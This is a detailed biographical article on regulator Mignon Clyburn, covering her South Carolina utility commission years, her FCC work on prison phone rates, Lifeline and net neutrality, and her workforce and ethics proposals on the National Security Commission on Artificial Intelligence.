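# The career of Mignon Clyburn, utility and telecommunications regulator and member of the US commission on AI and national security

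## Newspaper publisher and utility regulator in South Carolina, 1984–2009

Mignon Clyburn is an American regulator who served from 2009 to 2018 on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that oversees telephone, broadcasting, cable and wireless services. She was its first African American woman commissioner and, as acting chair for part of 2013, the first woman to lead it. She later served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress created to advise the government. Before joining the FCC, she spent 25 years in South Carolina, first at a newspaper and then at the state's utility regulator.

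### The Coastal Times

Clyburn graduated from the University of South Carolina in 1984 with a degree in business administration, specialising in banking, finance and economics. That year she joined The Coastal Times, a Black weekly newspaper in Charleston, where she worked for 14 years. South Carolina ETV, the state's public broadcaster, says her family founded the paper. Clyburn told the Senate in 2009 that she had helped build the business from the ground up.

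Because the newspaper was small, Clyburn did most of the jobs herself. Her résumé, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations of Mignon L. Clyburn and Meredith Attwell Baker* (2009), lists her as editor, delivery person, general manager and publisher. The paper covered Charleston's African American community, and her *Statement of Mignon L. Clyburn* (2009) to the same committee described its readers as people whose stories the mainstream press rarely told. She also produced a public affairs programme, The Coastal Times Today, for a local television station in 1991 and 1992.

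She also spoke often on Charleston radio stations. During her first year at the FCC, she told The Hill (*Clyburn aims to help consumers, minority media at FCC*) that those stations had since changed hands and no longer served Black listeners. When the Senate Commerce Committee asked her about media ownership in 2009, she answered as a former newspaper owner that Americans benefit from a variety of voices on the air.

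### How a utility commission sets prices

A state utility commission sets prices for services such as electricity and water because most households have only one network for each, so competition does not keep prices down. Its main tool is the rate case, a proceeding that resembles a trial. The company sets out its costs and asks for new rates, and consumer groups, large customers and others contest the figures. The commissioners then decide which costs customers should pay and what return the company may earn on its investment.

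Suppose an electric company has $1 billion invested in power stations and lines, and the commission allows it a return of 8 per cent, or $80 million a year (the figures here are invented). Fuel, wages, depreciation and taxes come to another $320 million, so the company may collect $400 million. If it sells 4 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the average price is 10 cents, and a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $100. If the commissioners had allowed 7 per cent, the company could have collected $10 million a year less, and the same home would have paid $97.50. With such sums at stake, utilities take a close interest in who sits on a commission.

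Clyburn's commission, the Public Service Commission (PSC), regulated South Carolina's investor-owned electricity, gas, water and sewerage companies, as well as telephone companies. According to the Benton Institute's *Getting to Know FCC Hopeful Clyburn*, it also regulated household movers, passenger carriers and hauliers of hazardous waste.

### Election by the legislature

In South Carolina, the General Assembly (the state legislature), rather than voters or the governor, elects these commissioners. In Clyburn's time, most seats matched the state's congressional districts. The legislature elected her to the Sixth District seat in May 1998, and she took office that July. The district covered five whole counties and parts of eleven others, and her father, Jim Clyburn, had represented it in Congress since 1993.

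The legislature re-elected her in 2002, 2004 and 2006. These elections were close together because of an overhaul of the commission that began while she was chair. The Public Service Commission of South Carolina's *Commissioner Mignon L. Clyburn* dates her term as chair from July 2002 to June 2004 (some biographies give July 2004), and she managed a staff of about 80. In April 2003 The State, a newspaper in Columbia, reported that legislators were debating how to reform the commission after severe criticism of the commissioners' competence. One complaint was that the agency had failed to regulate a utility properly. Officials called the failure a mistake rather than a sign of staff problems, and Clyburn told the paper that it could be remedied.

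The legislature's remedy, a 2004 act, went further by setting up a committee to screen candidates and nominate them to the General Assembly, as the South Carolina General Assembly's *Report as to the Qualifications of Candidates* explains. Candidates needed substantial experience in one of eight fields, among them finance and economics, accounting, engineering and law, unless three-quarters of the committee agreed to an exception. The act also staggered the commissioners' terms, so Clyburn's seat came up again after two years. Four of the seven commissioners left in 2004, but Clyburn stayed. This suggests that legislators did not hold the PSC's troubles against her personally, though such elections depend on alliances as well as performance.

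Clyburn also held leadership posts in regional and national associations of utility regulators. She chaired the Southeastern Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners in 2003–2004. From 2006 she led the national association's Washington Action Committee, which follows bills in Congress that affect state regulators. During those years the association took positions on emergency calls over internet telephones, caller ID fraud and climate legislation, and it supported federal grants for states to collect broadband data. She also spoke to members of the Congressional Black Caucus in 2001 and 2003 for one of the association's programmes, which helped outside firms compete for business with investor-owned utilities.

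### Her record on telephones and reactors

The record of Clyburn's individual votes and statements at the PSC is sparse, so it is hard to establish what she argued for there. The sharpest criticism came from Art Brodsky, then communications director of Public Knowledge, a Washington group that campaigns for open networks. Brodsky (2009) wrote in *New FCC Appointee Could Face Choice Between Obama's Agenda and AT&T's* that she had gone along with the commission's usual tilt towards the Bell companies, the regional heirs of the old AT&T telephone monopoly. A lawyer told him that the PSC would rule for AT&T even if AT&T argued that the sky was purple and a competitor argued that it was blue.

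The main example in Brodsky's HuffPost piece was BellSouth's attempt to sell long-distance service in the state. The PSC approved the plan in 1997, a year before Clyburn arrived, but the Justice Department and the FCC both rejected it. BellSouth tried again in 2002, again with the state's support, and succeeded. This is fair evidence that the commission was friendly to BellSouth before and during Clyburn's time, but weak evidence about Clyburn herself, since Brodsky cited no vote or opinion of hers and relied on unnamed lawyers for the claim that she had long supported such policies. Gigi Sohn, a co-founder of Public Knowledge, later conceded in the Benton Institute's *FCC's Mignon Clyburn* that many people, out of fear, had misjudged what kind of commissioner she would be.

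In a 2005 case that the Senate record spells Nuxoc Communications v. Public Service Commission, a company sued Clyburn and the other commissioners in their official capacity over two final orders against it. A federal district court ruled for the commissioners in 2009. The ruling supports the legality of the orders but does not settle whether they were good for competition.

Clyburn told the Senate Commerce Committee in written answers that mobile phones had taken business from traditional telephone companies, so the PSC had to make large adjustments to the state's universal service fund, which supports telephone service. She also wrote that new technologies had created gaps in emergency calling and that changes in the market had put some services outside the commission's authority.

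The most consequential decision of Clyburn's time on the commission came in February 2009, months before she left. South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) had applied to build two nuclear reactors at its V.C. Summer site under a new state law, the Base Load Review Act. Under ordinary rate-making, a company builds a plant and then has to show that it spent the money prudently. The act moved that judgement to before construction (South Carolina General Assembly, 2007). If the commission approved a schedule and a budget and the company kept to them, the plant's capital costs would count as prudent.

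The Public Service Commission of South Carolina described the hearing as one of its most significant cases of the year, and the application as the first for a nuclear plant under the act. After three weeks of hearings in December 2008, the commission unanimously approved the reactors and allowed SCE&G to recover some of its financing costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Key developments for three US projects* (2009). Clyburn was a member at the time, so the unanimous vote implies that she voted in favor. Environmental groups had argued that efficiency and renewable energy could meet demand. The Electricity Forum's *Lower usage doesn't stop utility building plans* reported that opponents shouted at the commissioners that they had sold out the state's ratepayers. As a condition of approval, SCE&G had to produce a detailed plan for energy efficiency and conservation, which answered part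 of the environmental groups' objection.

Customers then paid for the reactors through a series of rate increases. Burris reported in *Controversial Base Load Review Act allows regulated utilities to recover finance costs* that one later increase raised about $69 million for the company and added roughly $4 a month to the bill of a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. SCE&G and its state-owned partner, Santee Cooper, abandoned the reactors in July 2017. By then SCE&G had raised rates nine times to pay for them, adding 18 per cent to the average bill, according to Ballotpedia's *South Carolina Public Service Commission*. Clyburn shares responsibility for the original approval, but the legislature wrote the rule that put so much of the risk on customers, and the project continued for eight years after she left for Washington.

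### Nomination to the FCC

The FCC has five commissioners when full. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and the president picks one as chair. No more than three may belong to the same party, which usually gives the president's party a majority of one. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Announces Nomination of Mignon Clyburn to Democratic FCC Spot* (2009) noted that one seat goes by custom to a state regulator. The previous holder of that seat, the Republican Deborah Taylor Tate, had left in January 2009.

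President Barack Obama announced on April 29, 2009, that he intended to nominate Clyburn, and he sent her name to the Senate on June 25. Michael Copps, the acting chair of the FCC, called her an excellent choice (*Statement of Acting Chairman Michael J. Copps*, 2009).

The press paid more attention to her father. Jim Clyburn was House Majority Whip, the third-ranking Democrat in the House, and had been officially neutral between Obama and Hillary Clinton in the 2008 presidential primary. The Hill's *Clyburn's daughter gets FCC nod* reported that people read his neutrality as a boost for Obama because he had been close to the Clintons. A Los Angeles Times blog (2009) recalled the episode and added, with evident irony, that there was probably no connection. Roll Call's *Obama Taps Clyburn's Daughter for FCC* (2009) opened by saying that the Clyburn clan was extending its reach into the administration.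 Brodsky worried instead that a commissioner whose family had political ambitions in South Carolina might find it hard to vote against AT&T, which was powerful there.

Jim Clyburn denied any part in it, telling The Hill that he had learned of her candidacy from the newspapers. The same article credited the national association of utility regulators with pushing for her. *Don't Mistake Her Kindness For Weakness*, Eggerton's interview with Mignon Clyburn for the trade magazine Broadcasting & Cable, reported that she had not actively campaigned for the post but counted her father among the political contacts who had helped. Both accounts can be true, since a whip's daughter can benefit from his name even if he asks for nothing. The family tie may explain why the White House picked her over another state commissioner, but it does not show that she was unqualified. The seat customarily went to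 a state regulator, and she had been one for 11 years.

Senators of both parties took that view at her hearing on July 15. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced her and said the PSC regulated powerful industries, so the FCC's work would not be new to her. The state's other senator, the conservative Jim DeMint, joked that he, Jim Clyburn and another Democratic congressman were for once in complete agreement.

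Her answers were cautious and could have given some hope to both allies of the telephone companies and consumer advocates. When Mike Johanns of Nebraska asked whether the wireless industry needed more regulation or less, she called for balanced, smart regulation. On the internet, she added that regulators should stand back where enough companies competed. She applied the same test to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat lawful traffic alike. She told Maria Cantwell of Washington that a truly competitive market might not need such rules, but that areas with one or two providers, or none, were different.

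The Senate confirmed Clyburn and the Republican nominee Meredith Attwell Baker on July 24 by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote. TV Technology's *Senate Confirms Clyburn and Baker for FCC* reported that Clyburn became the third Democrat and that the two appointments brought the FCC to full strength for the first time since January. She received the remainder of a five-year term. ARRL's *Baker, Clyburn Confirmed by Senate* (2009) identified it as Tate's, expiring on June 30, 2012, while Next TV's *Senate Confirms Clyburn to Full FCC Term* later attributed it to Jonathan Adelstein, a Democrat who had moved to the Department of Agriculture.

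On August 3, 2009, Clyburn took the oath in Columbia before Matthew J. Perry Jr., a federal judge and former civil rights lawyer, and left the PSC for Washington.

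## Prison phone rates, Lifeline and net neutrality at the FCC, 2009–2018

Clyburn spent almost nine years on the FCC, in its Democratic majority until January 2017 and in the minority afterwards. She led the agency for five and a half months in 2013, during which it adopted the measure for which she is best known, the first federal cap on the price of interstate calls from prisons and jails.

### Acting chair, May to November 2013

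When Chairman Julius Genachowski left in May 2013, President Obama named Clyburn acting chair. She took over on May 20 and became the first woman to lead the FCC. A chair has one vote, like every other commissioner, but also directs the staff and decides which proposals come up for a vote. With two seats empty, Clyburn needed a vote from either the Democrat Jessica Rosenworcel or the Republican Ajit Pai to pass anything.

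In July 2013 the three commissioners approved SoftBank of Japan's $21.6 billion purchase of a controlling stake in Sprint, then the third-largest US mobile company. Clyburn expected the investment to speed up mobile broadband and strengthen competition. The case for the deal was that it would make Sprint a stronger rival to Verizon and AT&T, which were much larger. In 2020 Sprint merged with T-Mobile, which had hired Clyburn to advise on the merger.

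The FCC's *Office of Former Commissioner Clyburn Headlines* lists smaller matters from the same months. Two days after she took over, the agency announced $485 million for rural broadband, which must largely have been her predecessor's work. In June she promoted an upcoming application period for low-power FM licences, which go to non-commercial stations with a range of a few miles. Such stations were one way to address her complaint that Charleston's radio no longer served Black listeners. Tom Wheeler succeeded her as chair on November 4.

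### Why calls from prison cost so much

A prison or jail usually signs a contract with one telephone company. People held there cannot choose another, and they and their families pay for the calls. Companies compete for the contract by offering the facility a share of the revenue, known as a site commission. This competition can push prices up, because a company with low rates has less revenue to share. If a call costs 10 cents a minute to provide and the jail takes half the revenue, the company must charge 20 cents a minute to break even.

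Some of this money paid for things that had little to do with telephones. The FCC's *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Services* (2013), the order adopted under Clyburn, cited the inmate welfare fund of Orange County, California, which had a budget of about $5 million in 2010 and spent 74 per cent of it on staff salaries. Less than 1 per cent went on services, supplies and training for educational programmes.

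Martha Wright of Washington, D.C., whose grandson was in prison, petitioned the FCC with others in November 2003. They asked it to ban exclusive phone contracts at privately run prisons, along with rules that allowed only collect calls, which the recipient pays for. They filed an alternative proposal in 2007. The FCC did not formally propose rules until December 2012, under Genachowski, a month after campaigners had sent it 36,690 comments in favour of price caps.

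Clyburn held a workshop on prison phone rates in July 2013 and brought an order to a vote on August 9. The head of the phone company Telmate told the workshop that call volumes had risen by as much as 300 per cent where it had cut prices to 16 cents a minute or less. A lawyer for the petitioners put the increase in New York at 36 per cent. Both figures suggested that high prices were keeping families from talking. The FCC also cited studies that associated family contact with lower reoffending, although prisoners with close families may be less likely to reoffend anyway.

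### The 2013 order and Pai's dissent

The order passed two to one, with Clyburn and Rosenworcel in favour and Pai against. It capped interstate rates at 21 cents a minute for debit and prepaid calls and 25 cents for collect calls. Companies could still pay site commissions but could no longer count them among the costs they recovered from callers. Rates also had to reflect costs, and the FCC would presume that rates of up to 12 cents a minute, or 14 cents for collect calls, did so.

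In Georgia, a collect call to another state could cost $3.95 plus 89 cents a minute, or $17.30 for 15 minutes. Under the cap, the same call could cost at most $3.75, a cut of 78 per cent, and a prepaid call at most $3.15. In New Mexico, which had already reformed its rates, 15 minutes could cost as little as 65 cents. Deaf prisoners and their families sometimes paid far more than other callers. One Maryland family paid $20.40 for nine minutes through a relay service, in which an operator passes messages between the two sides.

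Pai said he would have supported simple and reasonable caps. His main objection was that a single cap ignored the difference between large prisons and small jails, where companies spread their costs over fewer calls. The FCC had based the 21-cent cap largely on the costs of Pay Tel, which served only jails. Pay Tel's average cost was 20.8 cents a minute, so Pai reasoned that many of its jails must cost more than 21 cents a minute to serve. CenturyLink, another provider, reported costs of up to 70.9 cents a minute in jails with 100 or fewer inmates. Pai predicted that some jails would cut security or end phone service, and that the order would lead to years of litigation.

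The majority replied that it had used the highest company-wide costs on record and would grant waivers in unusual cases. The companies that supplied the figures also stood to gain from high caps. Even so, Pai had found a real weakness, and the FCC later set different caps for facilities of different sizes.

He was also right about the litigation. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement that rates reflect costs, along with the 12- and 14-cent benchmarks, but left the FCC's main caps in place. These took effect in February 2014 and remained the national limit on interstate calls until 2021.

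### The fight over in-state calls

Most calls from prisons and jails stay within one state, so the 2013 caps did not cover them. On October 22, 2015, Clyburn, Wheeler and Rosenworcel voted to extend price caps to in-state calls, while Pai and his fellow Republican Michael O'Rielly dissented (FCC, *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Services*, 2015). The cap for prepaid calls was 11 cents a minute in prisons and 14 to 22 cents in jails, depending on their size. A 15-minute prepaid call from a prison would have cost at most $1.65.

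The appeals court suspended these caps before they took effect. In 2016 the FCC tried to meet some of the objections by raising the caps so that companies could recover more of their costs, including payments that reimbursed facilities for their own expenses (FCC's *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Services* (2016)). The court suspended the higher caps too.

Pai became chair in January 2017, while the case was still pending. Within days the FCC's lawyers told the court that they would no longer defend the in-state caps or the use of industry-wide average costs to calculate them, which left lawyers for Wright's side to defend both. On June 13 the court ruled that the FCC had no authority to cap the price of in-state calls. The Verge's *The FCC can't cap the cost of in-state prison phone calls* called the decision a massive blow to inmates and their advocates. The law at the time required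 the FCC to ensure that payphone companies were fairly compensated. The judges read this as a power to protect the companies from being paid too little, not to lower in-state prices. They also rejected the FCC's treatment of site commissions.

The FCC could still regulate interstate calls, and in 2021 it lowered those caps to 12 cents a minute in prisons and 14 cents in large jails (FCC, *Rates for Interstate Inmate Calling Services*, 2021). Only Congress could extend its authority to in-state calls, and it did so in the Martha Wright-Reed Act, which became law in January 2023, eight years after Wright's death. The act also covers video calls, requires all rates to be just and reasonable, and allows the FCC to rely on industry-wide average costs. It removed two of the main legal obstacles that had defeated the 2015 order.

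### The caps since 2024

In July 2024, six years after Clyburn left, the FCC used its new authority to cap rates at 6 to 12 cents a minute and ban site commissions. A 15-minute call from a large jail would cost at most 90 cents, down from $11.35 according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FCC Raises Phone Rate Caps, Increasing Burden on Poor Families*, which also reported projected savings for families of at least $500 million a year.

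Many facilities never had to comply with the 2024 caps. In mid-2025 the FCC, by then under Republican control, postponed the deadlines to April 2027, and in October it replaced the caps with higher ones, which companies have had to follow since April 6, 2026. The current figures below include an extra 2 cents a minute that companies may charge to cover a facility's own costs.

| Facility, by average daily population | 2024 cap per minute | Current cap per minute | 15 minutes at the current cap |
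|---|---|---|---|
| Prisons | $0.06 | $0.11 | $1.65 |
| Jails, 1,000 or more | $0.06 | $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Jails, 350–999 | $0.07 | $0.12 | $1.80 |
| Jails, 100–349 | $0.09 | $0.13 | $1.95 |
| Jails, 50–99 | $0.12 | $0.15 | $2.25 |
| Jails, 0–49 | $0.12 | $0.19 | $2.85 |

Video calls may cost between 19 and 44 cents a minute. The ban on site commissions remains, but Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, argued that a footnote could still allow some payments above the extra 2 cents, according to Prison Phone Justice's *FCC releases final version order gutting 2024 phone cap regulations*.

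The FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communication Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025) explains how the agency arrived at the higher figures. The agency divided companies' costs by billed minutes only, whereas in 2024 it had used all minutes, including those that were free to the caller. Since unbilled minutes were 7.8 per cent of the total, this change alone raised the average cost per minute by about 8.5 per cent. The FCC also counted all the companies' reported spending on safety and security, such as monitoring calls.

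The security figures are a weak basis for setting prices. They appeared to show that security cost more per minute in large facilities than in small ones, the opposite of what the FCC expected. The agency traced this almost entirely to how two companies, Securus and ViaPath, divided costs in their accounts.

The FCC also argued that the 2024 caps put phone service at risk in small jails. Its main example was Baxter County, Arkansas, where Sheriff John Montgomery shut off the jail's phones on March 30, 2025, two days before the new caps for smaller jails were due. *When Phone Calls Are Shut Off for Prisoners* (Quandt, 2026) described a father who spent three months in the jail awaiting trial. His two younger children had no contact with him, because the jail does not admit visitors under seven.

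Pai had predicted this outcome in 2013, but it seems to have been rare. Bertram (2025) wrote in *Bowing to pressure from jails and companies, FCC raises phone rate caps* that Baxter County was the only case the FCC could cite of a sheriff ending service because of the 2024 rules, and that thousands of facilities had adopted the lower rates. The current caps have little effect in prisons. Filter's *FCC Dismantles Its Prison and Jail Phone Call Price Caps* reported that 94 per cent of US prisons already charged less.

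In October 2026 a federal appeals court upheld most of the 2024 order, including the ban on site commissions, according to UCC Media Justice, a church ministry that had supported the order in court. A challenge to the 2025 caps is pending before the same court, which is expected to hear arguments in 2027. Law360's *Ga. Sheriff Says Call Rate Cap Waiver Needed For Rural Jails* reported that a Georgia sheriff had backed a large provider's request to exceed the current caps.

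The highest current cap for voice calls is 19 cents, below the 21 cents that Clyburn's 2013 order allowed, and today's caps also apply to calls within states. Extending the limits to those calls required an act of Congress, but her order established that the FCC would cap these prices. Its interstate caps survived when the more ambitious rules of 2015 failed.

### Lifeline

Lifeline has subsidised telephone service for low-income households since the 1980s. The money comes from a charge that telephone companies generally pass on to customers. On March 31, 2016, the FCC voted 3–2 to let households use the $9.25 monthly subsidy for broadband as well. Clyburn had championed the change, arguing that people without internet access struggled to apply for jobs or do their schoolwork.

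The commissioners disagreed most sharply about spending. Pai and O'Rielly wanted a fixed limit to protect the customers who paid for the programme, but eligible households could then lose help once the money ran out, perhaps in a recession, when more of them would need it. Shortly before the vote, Clyburn reportedly reached a compromise with the two Republicans that would have capped Lifeline at $2 billion a year.

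The agreement collapsed that day, after other Democrats objected and the FCC delayed its meeting for several hours. Clyburn said the compromise would not have fully achieved her vision for the programme. The Republicans blamed pressure from Wheeler. She then voted with the Democrats for a budget of $2.25 billion, which would prompt a review if spending approached it but would not cut anyone off. She was willing to bargain across party lines on a programme she cared about, but could not, or would not, keep to the bargain when her own side opposed it.

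In February 2017, soon after Pai became chair, FCC staff withdrew approval from nine companies that the agency had recently cleared to offer Lifeline broadband. Pai said that the previous leadership had rushed the approvals in its last weeks and that the law gave states the main role in approving providers. He added that more than 900 companies still took part. Clyburn replied that the decision would widen the gap in internet access and hurt businesses that had begun to rely on their approvals. One of the nine helped students do their homework online, and others planned to serve tribal lands.

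The same day, the FCC closed an inquiry into zero-rating, the practice of exempting chosen apps or websites from a customer's data limit. Clyburn objected that the new leadership was reversing earlier decisions without giving reasons, which she considered a breach of basic administrative procedure.

### Net neutrality

The FCC's power to enforce net neutrality depends on how it classifies broadband. US law allows much stricter regulation of a "telecommunications service", such as a telephone line, than of an "information service". In December 2010 Clyburn voted for rules that left broadband classified as an information service. An appeals court struck down most of the rules in January 2014 because they treated internet providers too much like telephone companies.

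On February 26, 2015, Clyburn, Wheeler and Rosenworcel voted to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service and to ban blocking, slowing and paid priority. The two Republicans voted against. Clyburn warned that without rules a provider could block, slow or charge extra for any traffic, for any reason or none. The rules applied everywhere, including in competitive markets, which she had suggested in 2009 might not need them.

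Pai began to undo the net neutrality rules in May 2017, when the FCC voted 2–1 to propose returning broadband to its earlier classification. Clyburn, then the only Democrat on the commission, dissented. She accused the majority of believing in "trickle-down internet economics", the idea that providers freed from regulation would pass on their savings and treat websites fairly. She also warned that reclassification would weaken the FCC's power to protect privacy and to support broadband through programmes such as Lifeline.

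The final vote, on December 14, was 3–2. Rosenworcel, who had returned to the commission, joined Clyburn in dissent. Clyburn said the majority was ignoring millions of public comments and leaving a toothless agency while a few very large companies controlled access to the internet. She feared most for small businesses and groups that organised online because traditional media overlooked them.

Pai answered that the internet had flourished under light regulation before 2015 and that rules designed for a telephone monopoly discouraged companies from building networks. Providers would still have to disclose how they managed traffic, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, could act against those that deceived customers. Clyburn considered this too little, because the commission would generally act only after the harm was done and might be unable to act against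 a provider that openly disclosed its practices.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules had reduced investment. The majority cited studies showing that investment had fallen after 2015, while defenders of the rules noted that several large providers had told investors the rules would not change their plans. Investment rises and falls for many reasons, so a two-year dip is weak evidence against the rules. After the repeal, the large providers did not openly start blocking websites or selling priority, which supports Pai's position, though state laws and the prospect of new federal rules may have restrained them.

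An appeals court upheld most of the repeal in 2019 but ordered the FCC to reconsider its effects on three matters, including Lifeline. The order partly supported Clyburn's warning. The FCC kept the repeal in place in 2020, then restored net neutrality in April 2024 under a Democratic majority. Another appeals court suspended the new rules before they took effect and struck them down in January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service under the law. The United States therefore has no federal net neutrality rules, although California and some other states have their own.

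Clyburn's second term had expired on June 30, 2017, but the law allowed her to stay on for a time. She announced her resignation in April 2018 and left on June 6, five days before the repeal took effect.

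## Workforce and ethics on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2019–2021

Two months after Clyburn left the FCC, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). She became one of its 15 members and worked on the government's shortage of technologists and the ethics of using AI. In 2020 and 2021 she testified to Congress for the commission, mostly about how to bring technical talent into government.

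### The members and Pallone's choice

Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for the commission in March 2018, and Congress included the commission in the defence authorisation act that became law in August. The act required members to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* described the commission as independent but part of the executive branch. Unlike the two agencies where Clyburn had served, it could only make recommendations.

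The leaders of both parties on six congressional committees each chose one commissioner. The defence secretary chose two more and the commerce secretary one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, became vice chair. According to Inside Defense, the members also included Oracle chief executive Safra Catz, Amazon cloud chief Andy Jassy, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Andrew Moore, who had just taken over Google's cloud AI unit. Most of the others came from research institutions, the defence establishment or In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund. Clyburn was the only former utility and communications regulator.

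Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC, chose Clyburn for the commission. Sources differ on whether he did so in 2018 or 2019, partly because he first filled the seat with a placeholder. On November 13, 2018, the legal deadline for appointments, he temporarily named Timothy Robinson to avoid losing the right to appoint someone, and told the House he would submit another name later (Pallone, 2018, *Appointment of Individual to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

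That rules out Inside Defense's suggestion that Clyburn was appointed by the deadline. Eggerton's *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission* reported her selection around mid-January 2019, when Pallone had become the committee's chairman. The NSCAI list of members gives his earlier title, which suggests he chose her before the new Congress met on January 3, though the title may date from his November filing. Pallone therefore picked her between mid-November 2018 and mid-January 2019. The commission held its first full session that spring, so her work began in 2019 in either case.

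### A university and a reserve for technologists

The commission divided its work among working groups called "lines of effort", and Clyburn served on the workforce and ethics groups. José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, chaired the workforce group, which interviewed more than 150 experts in AI and personnel management over a year and a half.

Griffiths and Clyburn presented the group's ideas to a House subcommittee on September 17, 2020 (transcript in House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Griffiths covered changes that agencies could make fairly quickly, such as AI courses for personnel staff, part-time posts for professors in government laboratories and an aptitude test to find recruits with a talent for computing. Clyburn argued that such reforms would not be enough.

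Clyburn proposed a US Digital Service Academy, a new federal university whose graduates would become civil servants. The government already paid for some students' degrees in return for service, but she considered these programmes too small and thought that students scattered among many universities would not develop a common professional culture. An interagency board would advise the academy, with help from a committee of business and academic leaders.

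In joint written answers after the hearing, the commissioners said that academy students would study technical subjects during the year and spend their summers as interns in government and at private companies. They would graduate without student debt and owe the government five years of work. Each year, agencies would report which skills they needed, so that the academy could match graduates to jobs. The commissioners had not settled whether the academy would charge tuition. Schmidt told the subcommittee that it would be able to, but Clyburn said six months later that students would attend free.

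Her other proposal, the National Reserve Digital Corps, was for people who wanted to help the government without leaving their jobs. Members would serve at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors and developers. Work later explained the number by comparing it to the National Guard's two days a month and two weeks a year. The corps would also offer scholarships modelled on the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which pays for students' degrees in return for military service.

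Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had attended Stanford on an ROTC scholarship, found this confusing. She had owed the Air Force far more than 38 days a year, and she asked whether the corps was a version of ROTC. Clyburn said it would follow that pattern but suit people who did not want a permanent military career. Schmidt then described it as a reserve, which would require employers to release members for their days of service. Clyburn apologised for the confusion. Both descriptions were partly right, because the proposal combined a reserve for working technologists with a scholarship for students.

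Robert Work credited Clyburn with one of the main ideas behind the scholarship. He told Congress in 2021 that she had "continually" reminded her colleagues that many people wanted to study science and technology but could not afford college. She had shown the same concern with cost at the FCC, where she campaigned for cheaper prison calls and subsidised broadband.

### Bias in face recognition

Clyburn made her best-known remarks on AI ethics at the same hearing, in reply to Anthony Brown, a Maryland Democrat. Brown was worried about soldiers and police using AI to identify targets. He cited a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, that face recognition systems could be 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. He also complained that the commission's early proposals hardly mentioned diversity.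 He said that less than 0.5 per cent of the $4.1 billion the Defense Department spent on university research went to historically Black colleges and other institutions that serve minorities.

Schmidt agreed that bias was a serious problem and suggested that researchers might find ways to remove it from the algorithms. Griffiths recommended testing systems in many conditions and recruiting a workforce that represented the country.

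Clyburn answered by describing an AI product she had used a few years earlier that did not detect her face. "I was invisible in a room," she said. She argued that such failures would continue unless a wider range of people helped design the products, and she presented the academy and the reserve corps as ways to bring them in.

Her example differed from Brown's because the product failed to detect a face, whereas the NIST figures concerned systems that confused one person with another. A failure to detect a face may leave someone unable to use a device, but a false match can lead the police to arrest the wrong person. Both errors can arise when developers train a system on too few faces from a particular group.

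NIST's results give some support to her view that it matters who builds these systems. Many American algorithms made more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, but several algorithms from China did not, most likely because their developers trained them on more East Asian faces. A diverse team may notice sooner that a group is missing from the data, but it can still overlook errors that only testing would reveal, so Griffiths's remedy is also needed.

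Later in the hearing, James Langevin, the subcommittee's chairman, asked how the United States could encourage rivals to use AI responsibly. Clyburn said that developers should build values into the technology from the start and that the United States should agree on norms with its allies and promote them. When he asked what Congress had most neglected, Schmidt and Griffiths named the workforce, and Clyburn named money.

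### Four priorities for the Pentagon

The commission published its final report on March 1, 2021. It ran to about 750 pages and contained more than 100 recommendations, many with draft legislation. It warned above all that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with the staff, software and computing systems to use AI widely. They also called for federal spending on AI research to rise to as much as $40 billion a year.

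Clyburn presented the workforce recommendations at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees on March 12 and named four priorities. The hearing appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

- **Technical careers.** The armed forces and the Pentagon's civilian service should create career fields in software development, data science and AI. Clyburn called the lack of them "arguably, the single most important issue impeding modernization". Schmidt gave an example: he had met a talented analyst of cyberattacks who was due to move to a non-technical post the following week.
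- **Junior leaders.** New officers, along with sergeants and their equivalents, should learn how to work with AI and when to trust its results.
- **Senior officers.** The Pentagon should reserve certain important posts for officers with a certificate in emerging technology. They could earn it through courses, earlier technical postings or time in industry and universities. The model was a 1986 law, the Goldwater-Nichols Act, which pushed officers to gain experience outside their own service by tying it to promotion.
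- **The academy.** Congress should found the US Digital Service Academy.

Clyburn put technical careers first because the government was losing people it already had. Many of the military and civilian experts the commission interviewed early on had since left government because they could not keep working on AI. Recruiting more graduates would do little good if they left for the same reason.

Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, raised this problem when he asked whether five years of required service would be enough. Clyburn answered that some people would always leave for higher pay, but many more wanted to serve and became frustrated by poor tools and slow promotion. Schmidt said former Defense Department staff had told him they left for more interesting work. Both answers suggested that the academy's value would depend on the less glamorous reforms on Clyburn's list.

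### The academy's cost and the seven-year wait

Stefanik asked what obstacles the academy faced. Clyburn acknowledged doubts about whether the country needed another service academy and how much it would cost. She said it would not be cheap and would take up to seven years to produce its first graduates. Even if Congress had acted at once, those graduates would have started work in about 2028, three years after the commission's deadline.

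Stefanik noticed the mismatch and asked what could be done sooner. Clyburn suggested the reserve corps, more scholarships tied to government service, and digital corps within individual agencies. The agency corps would follow the example of the Army's Medical Corps, which has its own rules for specialists and their promotion. When Mike Rogers, an Alabama Republican, asked about using existing universities, she again recommended more scholarships. She later brought up two-year colleges, saying she could not go home to South Carolina without mentioning them, and noted that they offer short professional certificates as well as degrees.

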